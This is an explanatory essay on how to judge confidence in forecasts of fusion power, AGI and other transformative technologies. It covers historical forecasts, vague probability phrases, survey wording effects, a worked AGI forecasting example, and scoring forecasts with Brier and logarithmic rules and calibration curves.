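# How to judge confidence in forecasts of transformative technology

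## What a confident forecast claims and what would justify it

A transformative technology is one that changes the economy and daily life about as much as farming or electricity did. Human-level artificial intelligence, fusion power and molecular manufacturing (building objects atom by atom) are the usual candidates. For each of them, some people forecast with great confidence that it will arrive soon, and others that it will not. Confidence here means the probability a person gives to a stated outcome by a stated date. Anyone who has to act on such a forecast, whether a government, an investor or a student choosing a career, needs to know whether evidence supports it.

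Confident, well-informed people have been wrong in both directions. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who discovered the atomic nucleus, said that anyone looking for a source of power in the transformation of atoms "was talking moonshine" (The Times, reprinted in Backreaction's *Advent calendar #23*, 2011). Nine years later, on 2 December 1942, the first nuclear chain reaction worked at the first attempt (ANS, *Anniversary*).

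In August 1955 the Indian physicist Homi Bhabha, president of a United Nations conference on atomic energy in Geneva, predicted that someone would find a way to control the release of fusion energy "within the next two decades" (reprinted in IAEA, 2008). By September 2026 no fusion experiment had produced more electricity than its own facility consumed (nuclear-news, *Nuclear fusion's moment of truth*, 2026).

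### What "I believe it is coming" can mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or beats people at most intellectual work, though exact definitions differ between forecasts. A person who says "I believe AGI is coming" may be reporting a probability, expressing a hope, or showing which side they are on, and may never have worked out which they mean.

In 2011, Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, gave a clear probability for AGI by 2028, which *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025) reports as 50%. More often, a listener has to ask for the number. *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, from If Anyone Builds It, describes how the physicist Isidor Rabi asked Enrico Fermi whether nuclear chain reactions were a serious prospect. Fermi answered "Nuts!" Rabi asked what that meant, and Fermi said there was a remote possibility. When Rabi asked what he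 meant by that, Fermi said 10 percent, which is a much higher probability than "Nuts!" suggests.

People can hope for things they think are unlikely. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hope* sets out the standard account, on which hoping for something means wanting it and thinking it possible. Somebody can therefore rationally and passionately hope for fusion power by 2035 while putting the chance at 3%. The mistake is to treat how strongly one wants something as an estimate of how likely it is.

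Loyalty is harder to spot because it sounds like conviction. In *Two Concepts of Belief Strength*, the philosopher Van Leeuwen (2022) separates "epistemic confidence", how close to knowledge a belief feels to the person who holds it, from "identity centrality", how much that person experiences the belief as part of their social identity. In Van Leeuwen's invented example, a young Afrikaner named Johan tells everyone that his late father opposed Apartheid, though he privately suspects that his father made this up. Johan is far surer that Istanbul used to be Constantinople, but he doesn't care about that at all. In a real example, a member of an American evangelical church told an anthropologist, "I don't believe it. But I'm sticking with it."

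Van Leeuwen's evidence is about religion, and it would be unfair to assume that technologists or their critics behave like religious believers. But the measurement problem carries over. Suppose a survey asks people to rate "AGI will arrive by 2035" from −3 (strongly disagree) to +3 (strongly agree). Either a +3 or a −3 could come from someone who has studied the evidence, or from someone whose friendships, job and self-image depend on the answer. Van Leeuwen expects contrary evidence to weaken epistemic confidence, but expects an identity belief to be more likely to end when the person falls out with the group or its leaders.

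Of the three, only the probability can be accurate or inaccurate. Someone can hope for fusion, or be a loyal member of a group, even if fusion never comes. A person who gives fusion electricity by 2040 an 80% chance is claiming that about four in five of all their 80% forecasts should come true.

In practice, the three are mixed together in a person's thinking. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed people with a background in machine learning about when humanity should build AGI. Those who answered "as fast as possible" held sharply different technical beliefs from those who answered "never". Their wishes could have shaped their beliefs. Their beliefs could equally have shaped their wishes, and reasonably so, since a person who has technical reasons to think AGI dangerous ought to want it later or not at all. An assessor cannot tell which happened from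 the correlation alone.

### Why one outcome settles little

It is tempting to judge Rutherford by 1942 and Bhabha by 1975. That is mostly a mistake, and Rutherford shows why.

Rutherford's talk was about firing protons at atoms with John Cockcroft and Ernest Walton's new accelerator. A collision could release far more energy than the proton had brought, but on average the method used more energy than it yielded. Backreaction compares it to fuelling an engine with antimatter made at the CERN laboratory. Rutherford was right about that method, but he left out another route, which depended on the neutron. The neutron came up in the same talk, and Nature's report, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), includes the expectation that it would prove "a very powerful weapon of research". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in London, read the newspaper account and realized while crossing a street that an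 element that gave off two neutrons for each one it absorbed could keep a reaction going by itself.

However, an incorrect published figure for the mass of helium led Szilard to choose beryllium as his first candidate, and beryllium cannot sustain a chain reaction. His forecast still proved right, while Rutherford's proved wrong even though his physics was sound. Nobody knew in 1933 whether a suitable element existed. If none had, people would now quote Rutherford's moonshine remark as an example of good judgement.

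Chance matters even where the reasoning is good. Early in 1958 Cockcroft told the press that he was "90 per cent certain" that a British machine called Zeta had produced a controlled fusion reaction. It had not: the neutrons that had raised the hope came from another process. The IAEA history nevertheless calls the statement a reasonable, honest estimate, and it may well have been. Someone who says 90% and means it should be wrong one time in ten. (British newspapers dropped the other 10 percent and announced a man-made sun.)

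How much a single outcome tells us about a forecaster depends on how extreme the forecast was. Suppose one person gave an event a 90% chance, another gave it 60%, and it happened. The first probability is only one and a half times the second, so the outcome is weak evidence about who knows more. If the second person had said 1%, the ratio would be ninety, and the evidence would be much stronger. The events of 1942 do little to discredit Fermi's 10% estimate, but they would have disproved a flat "never".

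### Calibration and resolution

We can judge a forecaster's confidence by looking at many forecasts, and weather is the easiest example. Suppose three forecasters work in a town where it rains on 60 of the next 200 days.

If a forecaster says "30% chance of rain" every morning and it rains on exactly 30% of days, the forecasts have perfect *calibration*, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. But they don't help anyone decide which days to carry an umbrella.

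A colleague looks at the clouds and forecasts a 90% chance of rain on 50 of the days and a 10% chance on the other 150. Rain falls on 45 of the 90% days and 15 of the 10% days, so the calibration is again perfect. The colleague's forecasts also have *resolution*, because they tend to be higher on rainy days than on dry ones.

The last forecaster sees the same clouds and sorts the days in the same way, but announces "it will rain" on the 50 days and "it will not" on the 150. The sorting is as good as the colleague's, but the calibration is bad, because five of the 50 days stay dry and 15 of the 150 are wet. Confident people talk about technology in roughly this way. A listener who had kept a record of the forecasts could still use them by treating "it will" as 90% and "it won't" as 10%. Without the record, the listener can't make that correction or know that one is needed.

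A person is justified in saying 90% if the things to which they give 90% happen about nine times in ten. They are worth consulting if they can also tell likely things from unlikely ones better than someone who gives everything the same average probability. Statisticians have scoring rules that combine both qualities into one number.

### Why transformative technology is a hard case

Weather forecasters can check their predictions every day, but events such as the opening of the first fusion power plant or the first arrival of AGI can happen only once, so nobody can test forecasts of them over many repetitions. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND, find that the field has no resolved forecasts on which to test calibration. A forecast resolves when someone judges it true or false,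 or records a numerical outcome, under rules written in advance. An assessor therefore has to rely on a person's forecasts about other things and on other people's forecasts about similar things, both of which are imperfect substitutes.

Long-range forecasters also get feedback late, and can go a whole career without the correction that a weather forecaster gets in a week. At Geneva in 1955, some scientists thought Bhabha highly optimistic, but he replied that his forecast was conservative and that fusion power might come even sooner, according to Time's *Science* (1955). Three years later, nearly all the scientists at the follow-up conference thought practical fusion was many years away, but Bhabha kept to the same date, according to Time's *Science* (1958). He died in 1966, nine years before that date.

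Judging a forecast also requires knowing what would count as fulfilling it. Bhabha promised a *method* for releasing fusion energy in his speech, but *Time* reported a promise of useful *electric power*, which is much harder to achieve. In 2022 the National Ignition Facility in California got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from a target, more than its lasers had delivered to that target, but the lasers consumed about 422 megajoules of electricity, according to TechSpot's *Fusion startups keep promising power plants, the physics still says otherwise* (2026). The "net energy gain" was therefore real for the target, but the facility as a whole used far more energy than the fusion released. Whether Rutherford's remark was wrong also depends on its wording, because another printed version limits it to the means and knowledge of the day, and that version was never wrong.

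People also misremember forecasts, which makes them harder to judge. *Time* reported that the American physicist Edward Teller guessed in 1958 that fusion power would not come before the end of the century, but according to the foreword to the IAEA history, he predicted that it would.

For AGI, the definition can matter more than anything else in the forecast. Sarma and colleagues cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers with a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour, which also requires businesses to put the machines to work. These dates are 69 years apart, yet a newspaper might well describe both targets in the same words. Definitions do not explain all the differences between forecasts, though. The RAND study also finds that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach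 very different conclusions.

Finally, the forecaster often stands to gain. According to *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy* (Neuhauser, 2026), the American company Helion reached a valuation of $15.5 billion by promising commercial fusion years ahead of its competitors. Helion had said that its Polaris prototype would demonstrate net electricity (more than the reactor takes in) as soon as 2024. The goal is now "demonstrating electricity from fusion", which requires only that some fusion energy become electricity. Helion says "net electricity" was not well defined and caused confusion. That may be sincere, but the new goal is also much easier to reach.

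Fusion companies have raised $14.2 billion since 2021, according to Marshall (2026) in *Fusion investments surge 69 percent as first company goes public*, though the technology is still unproven at commercial scale. A start-up with no clear route to revenue has a hard time raising its share of that money. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* similarly argues that shifting AGI dates often reflect funding cycles and competitive pressure.

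Having a stake in a forecast does not make it false, and people who say "not soon" have stakes too. The historian John Jenkin argues that Rutherford saw a way to atomic energy through neutrons but played it down in public because he feared a terrible new weapon. This reading of Rutherford's motive is hard to confirm, but if it is right, his famous dismissal of atomic energy did not reflect what he thought probable.

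### The inside view and the outside view

Two kinds of reasoning can support a forecast. One, the *inside view*, works from the details of the case. Most of the argument about Helion takes this view, and settling it requires a good deal of plasma physics. In 2026 the plasma physicist Timothée Nicolas published a paper concluding that a reactor like Polaris would probably not make enough fusion energy to cover its losses. The design also requires the fuel's ions to stay much hotter than the electrons around them, and another physicist, Karl Lackner, found that they probably would not. According to Neuhauser, Helion replies that its machine recovers electrical energy far more efficiently than older estimates suggest, and does so before the ions cool.

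Taking the *outside view* of fusion means setting aside the plasma physics and looking at the *base rate*, which is how often something has happened in a class of similar past cases. Every promise of net fusion electricity whose date has passed has been broken. That is a strong reason to doubt the next date, but a weak reason to conclude that fusion power will never arrive, because every technology that eventually works has a record of zero until it does, as atomic power had in 1933.

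The outside view can also reveal what the inside view leaves out. Rutherford's calculations for proton beams were sound, and rechecking them would not have revealed the neutron route. But he opened the 1933 discussion by recalling one at the same association's 1907 meeting, where Lord Kelvin had found the evidence for the transmutation of atoms unsatisfactory. Although a single case is hardly a base rate, it was a reminder that an eminent physicist's doubts about the atom could be wrong.

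The choice of reference class is the weak point. Bhabha defended his 20-year forecast by comparing fusion with fission, since less than fifteen years had passed since Fermi first released atomic energy in a pile. Teller compared fusion research in 1958 with flying a hundred years earlier, when nobody yet understood turbulent air. Both men reasoned from a similar past case, but their forecasts differed by decades. A broader class helps only if somebody has counted its cases fairly. Luke Muehlhauser's essay *Futurism's Track Record* suggests that educated opinion usually underrates what will become feasible, while futurists judge feasibility better but expect it too early. Muehlhauser calls these impressions, and one reader replied that anyone who does not pick past predictions systematically will end up with the spectacular hits and misses.

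An assessor of a confident forecast therefore has several questions to answer, in this order. What does the person claim, by what date and with what probability? How have their earlier forecasts turned out, and how well calibrated are people like them? How often have similar forecasts come true, about technology in general and about AI in particular? Would they say the same if they had nothing to hope for, fear or gain? Does the reasoning hold up? The assessor needs to answer these before asking how much the forecast should change anyone else's view.

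## Turning a confident statement into a checkable forecast

"AGI is close" and "fusion will never work" are not yet forecasts that anyone can score. To turn them into forecasts, an assessor has to settle five things, with the speaker if possible and otherwise from what the speaker has written:

1. What counts as arrival, in terms that a stranger could apply.
2. The date by which it will have happened.
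3. The probability, as a number.
4. Who decides whether it has happened, and on what evidence.
5. What the speaker expects to see within the next year or so if the view is right.

The near-term signs come last, but they are often the most useful part, because the main date may be decades away.

### What goes wrong when something is missing

In a review for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, Luke Muehlhauser tried to find out how accurate past forecasts that looked ten or more years ahead had been. His main finding was that it is hard to learn much from them, mostly because of how people made and recorded them.

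Many forecasters never specified what would make their forecasts true. One 1964 forecast was for "general immunization against bacterial and viral diseases" by 2000, which could mean one universal vaccine or several common ones. Another forecast from that year was for a central data store with "wide access" between 1971 and 1991. The growth of the internet made that true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands, millions or billions of people. By contrast, a 1977 forecast that American cars would average 27 to 29 miles per gallon in 2000 can be judged right or wrong.

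Even a precise forecast can be hard to check if the evidence is poor. A 1967 forecast put the number of Americans aged 14 and over at about 232 million by 2000. Researchers who tried to check it found two sources that disagreed substantially, one of which counted only people aged 15 and over. The forecaster could have avoided this problem by naming a source in advance. When no statistic is suitable, a forecaster can name a person to judge the outcome instead, though Muehlhauser warns that this is often too expensive.

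Most of the forecasts also came without a probability, which makes it hard to judge whether the forecaster was too confident. Someone whose predictions come true half the time is well calibrated if they gave each one a 50% chance, but badly overconfident if they gave each one 90%. A forecast without a date, such as "fusion power will come", can't be proven wrong because it could always come true later.

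Muehlhauser also points out two problems that careful wording does not fix. Some forecasts are too easy to be informative, such as a forecast that the world's population will still exceed five billion in ten years, so it helps to choose questions on which informed people disagree. The other problem is that forecasters often had little reason to try hard. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with even the most prominent long-range studies later checked their forecasts.

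### How likely is "likely"?

People asked for a probability tend to answer with a word. In March 1951 American intelligence analysts wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia should be considered "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, in *Words of Estimative Probability*, recalls that a State Department official asked him what odds that meant. Kent had meant about 65%, and the official had understood something much lower. Kent then asked the other members of the board, which had approved the sentence even though its members' figures ranged from 20% to 80%.

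Kent proposed a fixed scale, on which "probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12 points, and "almost certain" meant 93%, give or take about 6. Some colleagues laughed, others objected that it gave language a bogus precision, and Kent gave up trying to impose it. Vague wording could have serious consequences. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961, the American Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the chance of success at about 30%, according to *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2017). But the Chiefs wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance", which he took to mean that the odds were good.

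There is now much better evidence than anecdotes. Kucharski, in *CAPphrase*, a dataset published in 2026, asked more than 5,000 people in an online quiz to put a number on each of 19 phrases. Thimons (2026), in *Tidy Tuesday*, worked out the typical answers and their spread:

| Phrase | Median answer | Middle 80% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 95% | 90–99% |
| Likely | 75% | 60–85% |
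| Realistic possibility | 60% | 25–80% |
| Could happen | 40% | 15–60% |
| Unlikely | 20% | 5–30% |
| Almost no chance | 2% | 1–10% |

People agree fairly well on what phrases near the extremes mean, but much less on those in the middle. They agree least on "realistic possibility" out of the 19 phrases tested, which is a problem because British intelligence analysts use it officially. Kucharski's *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this* gives the official meaning as 40–50%, below the median answer. The quiz takers were mostly well-educated native English speakers, so I would not expect a general audience to agree more closely.

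Professional experience does not reliably remove the ambiguity of words like "likely". Ebert, Miller and colleagues (2025) asked 19 professional avalanche forecasters in Scotland about the terms in their own bulletins, and 10 took "likely" to mean a 50% chance or less (*End user and forecaster interpretations of the European Avalanche Danger Scale*).

An assessor should write the number into the forecast itself, because publishing a separate glossary helps less. Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, showed 924 people sentences from American intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the writers had meant. When the sentences gave only words, people's ranges overlapped with the official ranges for those words by 32% on average. Putting the official numbers in brackets after the word raised the overlap to 66%. A link to a table, or a box that appeared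 under the mouse pointer, made much less difference.

Percentages can convey useful information that vaguer terms lose, though the usual objection is that they imply more precision than anyone has. Friedman and colleagues tested this on 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament by rounding the percentages to coarser scales and measuring the change in the Brier score. This score is the average squared gap between the stated probability and what happened, so lower is better. Rounding to two values, roughly "probably" and "probably not", made the score 31% worse on average, and rounding to three made it 12% worse. Rounding to the seven steps of the official American scale made it less than 1% worse, except among the very best forecasters, whose scores worsened by about 6%.

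So the objection is partly right, since most people lose little by using seven well-defined steps, and nobody needs to agonize over whether to say 62% or 65%. However, the test assumes that writer and reader know exactly what each step means, and the other studies show they don't. The forecasts also looked only 76 days ahead on average, so they can't show how finely anyone can judge events decades away. They do count against the way people usually talk about technology, which is to say only that something will happen or that it won't.

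### How the question moves the answer

Even a numerical answer depends on the question. Sarma and colleagues took the dates 2047 and 2116 from a survey that the research group AI Impacts ran in October 2023. The respondents were 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues explain in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that the pooled forecast reached 50% in 2047 for machines that can do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and in 2116 for machines that can do the same for every *occupation*.

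Both of the survey's definitions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption." Sarma and colleagues therefore misdescribe the later target when they say it requires economic deployment as well as capability, a difference that would have explained much of the gap. An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so a machine that can do every task ought to be able to do every job, and the two dates should be close together.

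Grace and colleagues do not know why the answers to the two questions are so far apart. Only the question about tasks included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption. Before answering the question about occupations, people considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then tried to think of a job that would be among the last to be automated. Perhaps picturing one job that is hard to automate makes full automation seem further off.

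The survey also tested how wording affects forecasts. A random half of the respondents estimated the chance of an event within 10, 20 or 50 years, while the other half estimated how many years it would take for the chance to reach 10%, 50% or 90%. These are logically the same question, but for machines that can do every task, the first group's forecast reached 50% after 34 years and the second group's after 17. That 17-year difference is larger than the 13 years by which the combined forecast had moved closer since the summer of 2022, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT.

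When only one person is involved, the remedy is to ask both when they think an event will reach a given probability and how probable they think it is by a given date. Someone who gives AGI a 50% chance within 17 years and, a minute later, a 35% chance within 20 years has contradicted themselves, because the longer period includes the shorter one. The interviewer can point this out and let them settle on a number, since neither answer is obviously the real one.

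### Median, mode and range

A forecaster who names a single year may mean several things by it. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2028, 15% in 2029, 10% in 2030 and 8% in 2031, and spreads the remaining 47% thinly over later years and "never". The *mode*, the single most likely year, is 2028, even though this person thinks there is an 80% chance that AGI will not arrive that year. The *median*, the year by which the total chance reaches 50%, is 2031.

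This happened with *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid AI progress that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had a median of 2027 when the work began and 2028 by the time it was published. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, the team kept the story in 2027 because that was still Kokotajlo's modal year, "and because it would be annoying to change". Eli Lifland, a co-author, said in an interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that nearly all of the rest of the team also saw 2027 as one of the most likely years. He also said that a detailed story is less likely to come true than a vague one, and that the team accepted this in order to have specific hypotheses to discuss.

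I think that is a reasonable way to write a scenario, but readers can easily mistake the title for a forecast that the events will probably happen in 2027. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives Kokotajlo's median as of August 2025 as the end of 2029, and lists the earlier figures with their dates. Such a list makes changes in a forecaster's views much easier to follow, but few forecasters keep one.

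In forecasts like these, the median tends to be later than the mode because the distribution has a long tail of late dates. AI Futures Project explained to a reader that the tail exists partly because computing power and the research workforce will probably grow more slowly later on. If AGI has not arrived during the years of fast growth, the remaining probability is spread over many slower years.

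An assessor should ask for a range as well as a median, such as the years by which the chance reaches 10% and 90%. In the AI Impacts survey, the pooled forecast for machines that can do every task had a median of 2047 but gave a 10% chance by 2027. Someone planning for the worst might care more about the earlier date.

### A share of the vote is not a probability

Even specialists can easily lose track of what a number refers to. In 2025 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress up to 2030. It asked experts what percentage of LEAP panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened. The institute then reported that the average expert gave the rapid scenario a 23% chance, although the 23% was a forecast of the share of panelists who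 would choose it.

The share of a panel that an expert expects to choose "rapid" is different from the probability the expert gives to rapid progress. Suppose one expert gives rapid progress a 10% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 15% to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share of votes is 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.15, or 22.5%. A second expert gives rapid progress a 25% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and nobody to choose it if it doesn't. The expected share is then 0.25 × 0.90, which is also 22.5%. The two experts give the same answer, though the second thinks rapid progress is two and a half times as likely.

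Readers noticed the mistake, and the institute corrected its report to say that the average expert thinks 23% of panelists will choose the rapid scenario. The correction cannot show what respondents had in mind, and at least one admitted answering the simpler question by mistake. A scenario can also be the "best match" without coming true, because anyone who expects less progress than the slow scenario describes would still have to choose "slow".

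The institute had good reason to involve the panel, since people may disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, and a vote would settle the matter. It could have kept that advantage by asking each expert for the probability that "rapid" would get the most votes, and separately asking what the expert believed.

### A worked example

Suppose an acquaintance says in December 2026, "AGI within five years, I'm fairly sure."

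The two sides must first agree on what would count as AGI. Sarma and colleagues define it as AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, across many fields. "Most" is vague, and it isn't clear whether plumbing is included. After some discussion, the acquaintance agrees to a test based on 100 jobs drawn at random from the paid work that people do at a computer. AGI counts as having arrived when a single AI system can do 90 of them, without help, to a standard that clients accept from professionals. The deadline is 31 December 2031. Each side names a judge, and the two judges choose a third. If nobody has run the test by the deadline, the three judges vote on the published evidence.

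To find the probability, the assessor offers an imaginary choice between winning £100 if AGI arrives by the date and winning £100 if a coin lands heads. The acquaintance can't choose, so "fairly sure" here means 50%, which is much lower than most listeners would have guessed.

We can also convert a 50% chance of AGI within five years into a chance for the next twelve months. The simplest assumption is that the chance is the same each year, given that AGI has not already arrived. If this yearly chance is *h*, the chance of getting through all five years without AGI is (1 − *h*)⁵, which must equal 0.5, so *h* = 1 − 0.5^(1/5), or about 13%. The total chance of AGI then rises to 24% after two years, 34% after three, 43% after four and 50% after five. Dividing 50% by five gives 10%, which is too low because each later year's chance applies only if AGI has not arrived before then.

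This calculation is a useful check on overstatement. If the acquaintance had insisted on 90%, it would give a 37% chance of AGI by the end of 2027. Many people who would readily say 90% in five years would hesitate to accept that figure. They may reply that the yearly chance is low now and will rise later, which is coherent and probably more realistic than a constant rate. In that case they must expect something to change in the meantime, and they can say what they expect it to be.

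Waiting a year to see whether AGI arrives would settle very little. A sceptic's forecast of 5% within five years implies about 1% a year. The acquaintance gives 2027 an 87% chance of passing without AGI and the sceptic gives it 99%, so a year without AGI would hardly favour either of them. The assessor needs signs on which their forecasts differ more, and can find them by working out what must happen before AGI.

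One candidate is the length of the software tasks that AI can complete. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures this, and AI Futures Project bases its forecasts partly on the results. Suppose, for illustration, that the best systems now succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person a 40-hour week, and that the acquaintance thinks AGI must manage a working year, about 2,000 hours. Task length would then have to grow fiftyfold in five years, or about 2.2 times each year. By December 2027 it should be near 87 hours, a little over two working weeks. Sarma and colleagues suggest a similar trigger for governments, based on AI independently completing software projects that last several weeks.

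Software may be a special case, though, and the agreed test covers all computer work, so the second sign comes from running a trial of the test now. If the best system passes 20 of the 100 jobs, it needs to pass 70 more in five years, or 14 a year at a steady pace. Progress is seldom steady, so the acquaintance might reasonably commit to only 30 by December 2027.

A third sign applies if the acquaintance expects AI to speed up AI research. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) uses a milestone called the "Automated Coder", which is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. No company is likely to reveal that preference, so outsiders would have trouble telling when the milestone had been reached. The acquaintance could predict something more visible, such as an AI company publishing a research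 result and stating that AI chose the question, ran the experiments and wrote the paper without help.

For each sign, the assessor should ask both the acquaintance and the sceptic for a probability. Suppose the acquaintance gives the 30 jobs an 80% chance and the sceptic gives them 20%. If the sign appears, the acquaintance gave that outcome four times the probability the sceptic did, and if it doesn't, the ratio is reversed. If both say 80%, they agree about the coming year even if they disagree about 2031, so they should look for a different sign.

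## Scoring past forecasts

By the end of 2027 the acquaintance and the sceptic will each have a few resolved forecasts. Suppose the best AI system has passed at least 30 of the 100 jobs by then, which the acquaintance gave an 80% chance and the sceptic 20%. The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. The acquaintance therefore scores (1 − 0.8)², or 0.04, and the sceptic scores (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. Over many forecasts, an average of 0 is perfect, 1 means being completely certain and wrong every time, and always saying 50% gives 0.25.

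### Why stating one's real probability pays

*Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) proposed what is now called the Brier score because weather forecasters often found it easier to raise their scores by studying the scoring system than by studying the weather. Some simple scoring rules can be exploited in this way. One such rule sets a forecaster's score equal to the probability they gave to whatever happened, so higher is better. The *Scores FAQ* of Metaculus, a forecasting website, applies this rule to whether a fair die will land on six. A forecaster who gives the true probability, about 17%, averages 0.72, while one who says 5% averages 0.80, so the rule rewards exaggeration.

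The Brier score, where lower is better, penalizes exaggeration. Suppose a person believes an event has a 70% chance. If they say 70%, their expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7², or 0.21. If they say 90%, it is 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9², or 0.25, and if they say 100%, it is 0.30. In general, a person who believes *p* and states *q* has an expected score of *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The first term doesn't depend on what they state, and the second is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so only stating their true belief gives them the best expected score. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property *strictly proper*.

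The *logarithmic score* is also strictly proper. It is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, here with a minus sign so that lower is again better. For an 80% forecast, it is 0.22 if the event happens and 1.61 if it doesn't.

The logarithmic and Brier scores differ most when someone is nearly certain and wrong. A wrong forecast of 99% has a logarithmic score of 4.6, one of 99.9% has 6.9, and one of 100% has an infinitely bad score that no later success can offset. The Brier scores for the same mistakes are almost equal, at 0.980, 0.998 and 1. Metaculus prefers logarithmic scores because it wants good forecasts of consequential events with probabilities below 10% or above 90%. Good Judgment Open, another forecasting site, uses the Brier score, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025).

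The choice between the Brier and logarithmic scores matters especially for people who say flatly that a technology "will" or "won't" arrive. A weather forecaster who said "it will rain" on 50 days and "it will not" on 150 was wrong on 20 of the 200 days, for a Brier score of 0.10. A colleague who said 90% and 10% instead scored 0.09, and one who said 30% every morning scored a much worse 0.21. By the logarithmic score, though, the first forecaster's predictions are infinitely bad. Both results are reasonable, because the forecaster sorted the days very well but nobody should take the claims of certainty literally.

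### Splitting the score into its parts

A Brier score alone doesn't show whether a forecaster was overconfident, couldn't tell likely events from unlikely ones, or simply faced hard questions. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy found a way to separate these:

Brier score = calibration error − resolution + uncertainty

To use the formula, an assessor first groups the forecasts by stated probability and works out what share of each group came true. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, defines the terms as follows:

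- Calibration error is the squared gap between each group's stated probability and the share that came true, averaged over all the forecasts. It is zero for perfect calibration.
- Resolution is the squared gap between each group's share and the overall share of events that happened, averaged in the same way. More is better, which is why the formula subtracts it.
- Uncertainty is the overall share multiplied by one minus itself. It depends only on the events, and is highest, at 0.25, when half of them happen.

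(Some newer work, such as *Calibration in Context* (2026), says "miscalibration" for calibration error and "discrimination" for resolution. It also adds up the squared gaps for every possible outcome, as Brier originally did, which doubles the score on a yes-or-no question. Anyone comparing published scores should check which version they are looking at.)

Suppose a person has made ten forecasts at 90%, of which seven came true, and ten at 60%, of which six came true.

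| Forecasts | Came true | Score for each hit | Score for each miss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten at 90% | 7 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 2.50 |
| Ten at 60% | 6 | 0.16 | 0.36 | 2.40 |

The totals add up to 4.90, and dividing by 20 gives a Brier score of 0.245.

The 90% group is off by 0.2 and the 60% group is right, so the calibration error is ½ × 0.2² + ½ × 0², or 0.02. Thirteen of the 20 events happened, which is 65%. Each group's share differs from that by 0.05, so the resolution is 0.05², or 0.0025. The uncertainty is 0.65 × 0.35, or 0.2275. The score is the calibration error minus the resolution plus the uncertainty, or 0.02 − 0.0025 + 0.2275 = 0.245.

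Somebody who said 65% every time would have scored better, at 0.2275. This person did have a little knowledge, because the events they called 90% likely happened slightly more often than the ones they called 60% likely. But their overconfidence worsened their score eight times as much as that knowledge improved it.

Siegert's derivation of the formula also shows how a listener could correct for poor calibration. If the listener replaces every "90%" with 70% and leaves the 60% forecasts alone, the score falls to 0.225, slightly better than saying 65% every time. The correction improves the score by 0.02, which is exactly the calibration error. The listener can't correct poor resolution this way, because that would require knowing which of the 90% forecasts were the bad ones.

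The comparison with 65% is a little harsh, because nobody knew in advance that 65% of the events would happen. Someone with no idea might have said 50% each time and scored 0.25, slightly worse than the forecaster's 0.245. But under the logarithmic score, saying 50% each time gives 0.693, and the actual forecasts give 0.719, which is worse. The three misses at 90% account for the difference. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data, so an assessor should pick the rule before looking at the results.

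### Calibration curves

A *calibration curve* is a graph with the stated probability along the bottom and the share of forecasts that came true up the side. Perfect calibration is a diagonal line. The example above has only two points, one on the diagonal at 60% and one well below it at 90%.

The shape of the curve helps to distinguish overconfidence from a general tendency to forecast "yes". An overconfident person's points lie below the diagonal at the high end and above it at the low end, because events they call nearly certain happen less often than they forecast and events they call nearly impossible happen more often. In an early table of 85 rain forecasts, Brier reported that it rained 7% of the time when the forecast was under 20%, 29% when it was around 50%, and only 50% when it was 80% or more. These points all lie below the diagonal. The forecaster could tell wet periods from dry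 ones but expected rain too often. A similar curve for forecasts about new technology would suggest that the forecaster expects too many things to arrive on time, and a curve above the diagonal throughout would suggest that they expect too few.

With few forecasts, the shape of a calibration curve can depend on how the assessor groups them. Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan (2020), in *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers*, drew curves for 86 daily rain forecasts at Niamey in Niger. The curves looked drastically different when the same forecasts were sorted into nine, ten or eleven equal groups. To avoid this problem, they use an algorithm that merges neighbouring groups whenever the share of forecasts that came true would otherwise fall as the stated probability rises, so the assessor doesn't have to choose the groups. They also draw a band around the diagonal to show how far a perfectly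 calibrated forecaster's curve could stray by chance. A curve that stays inside the band gives little reason to call the forecaster badly calibrated.

### Ranges and whole distributions

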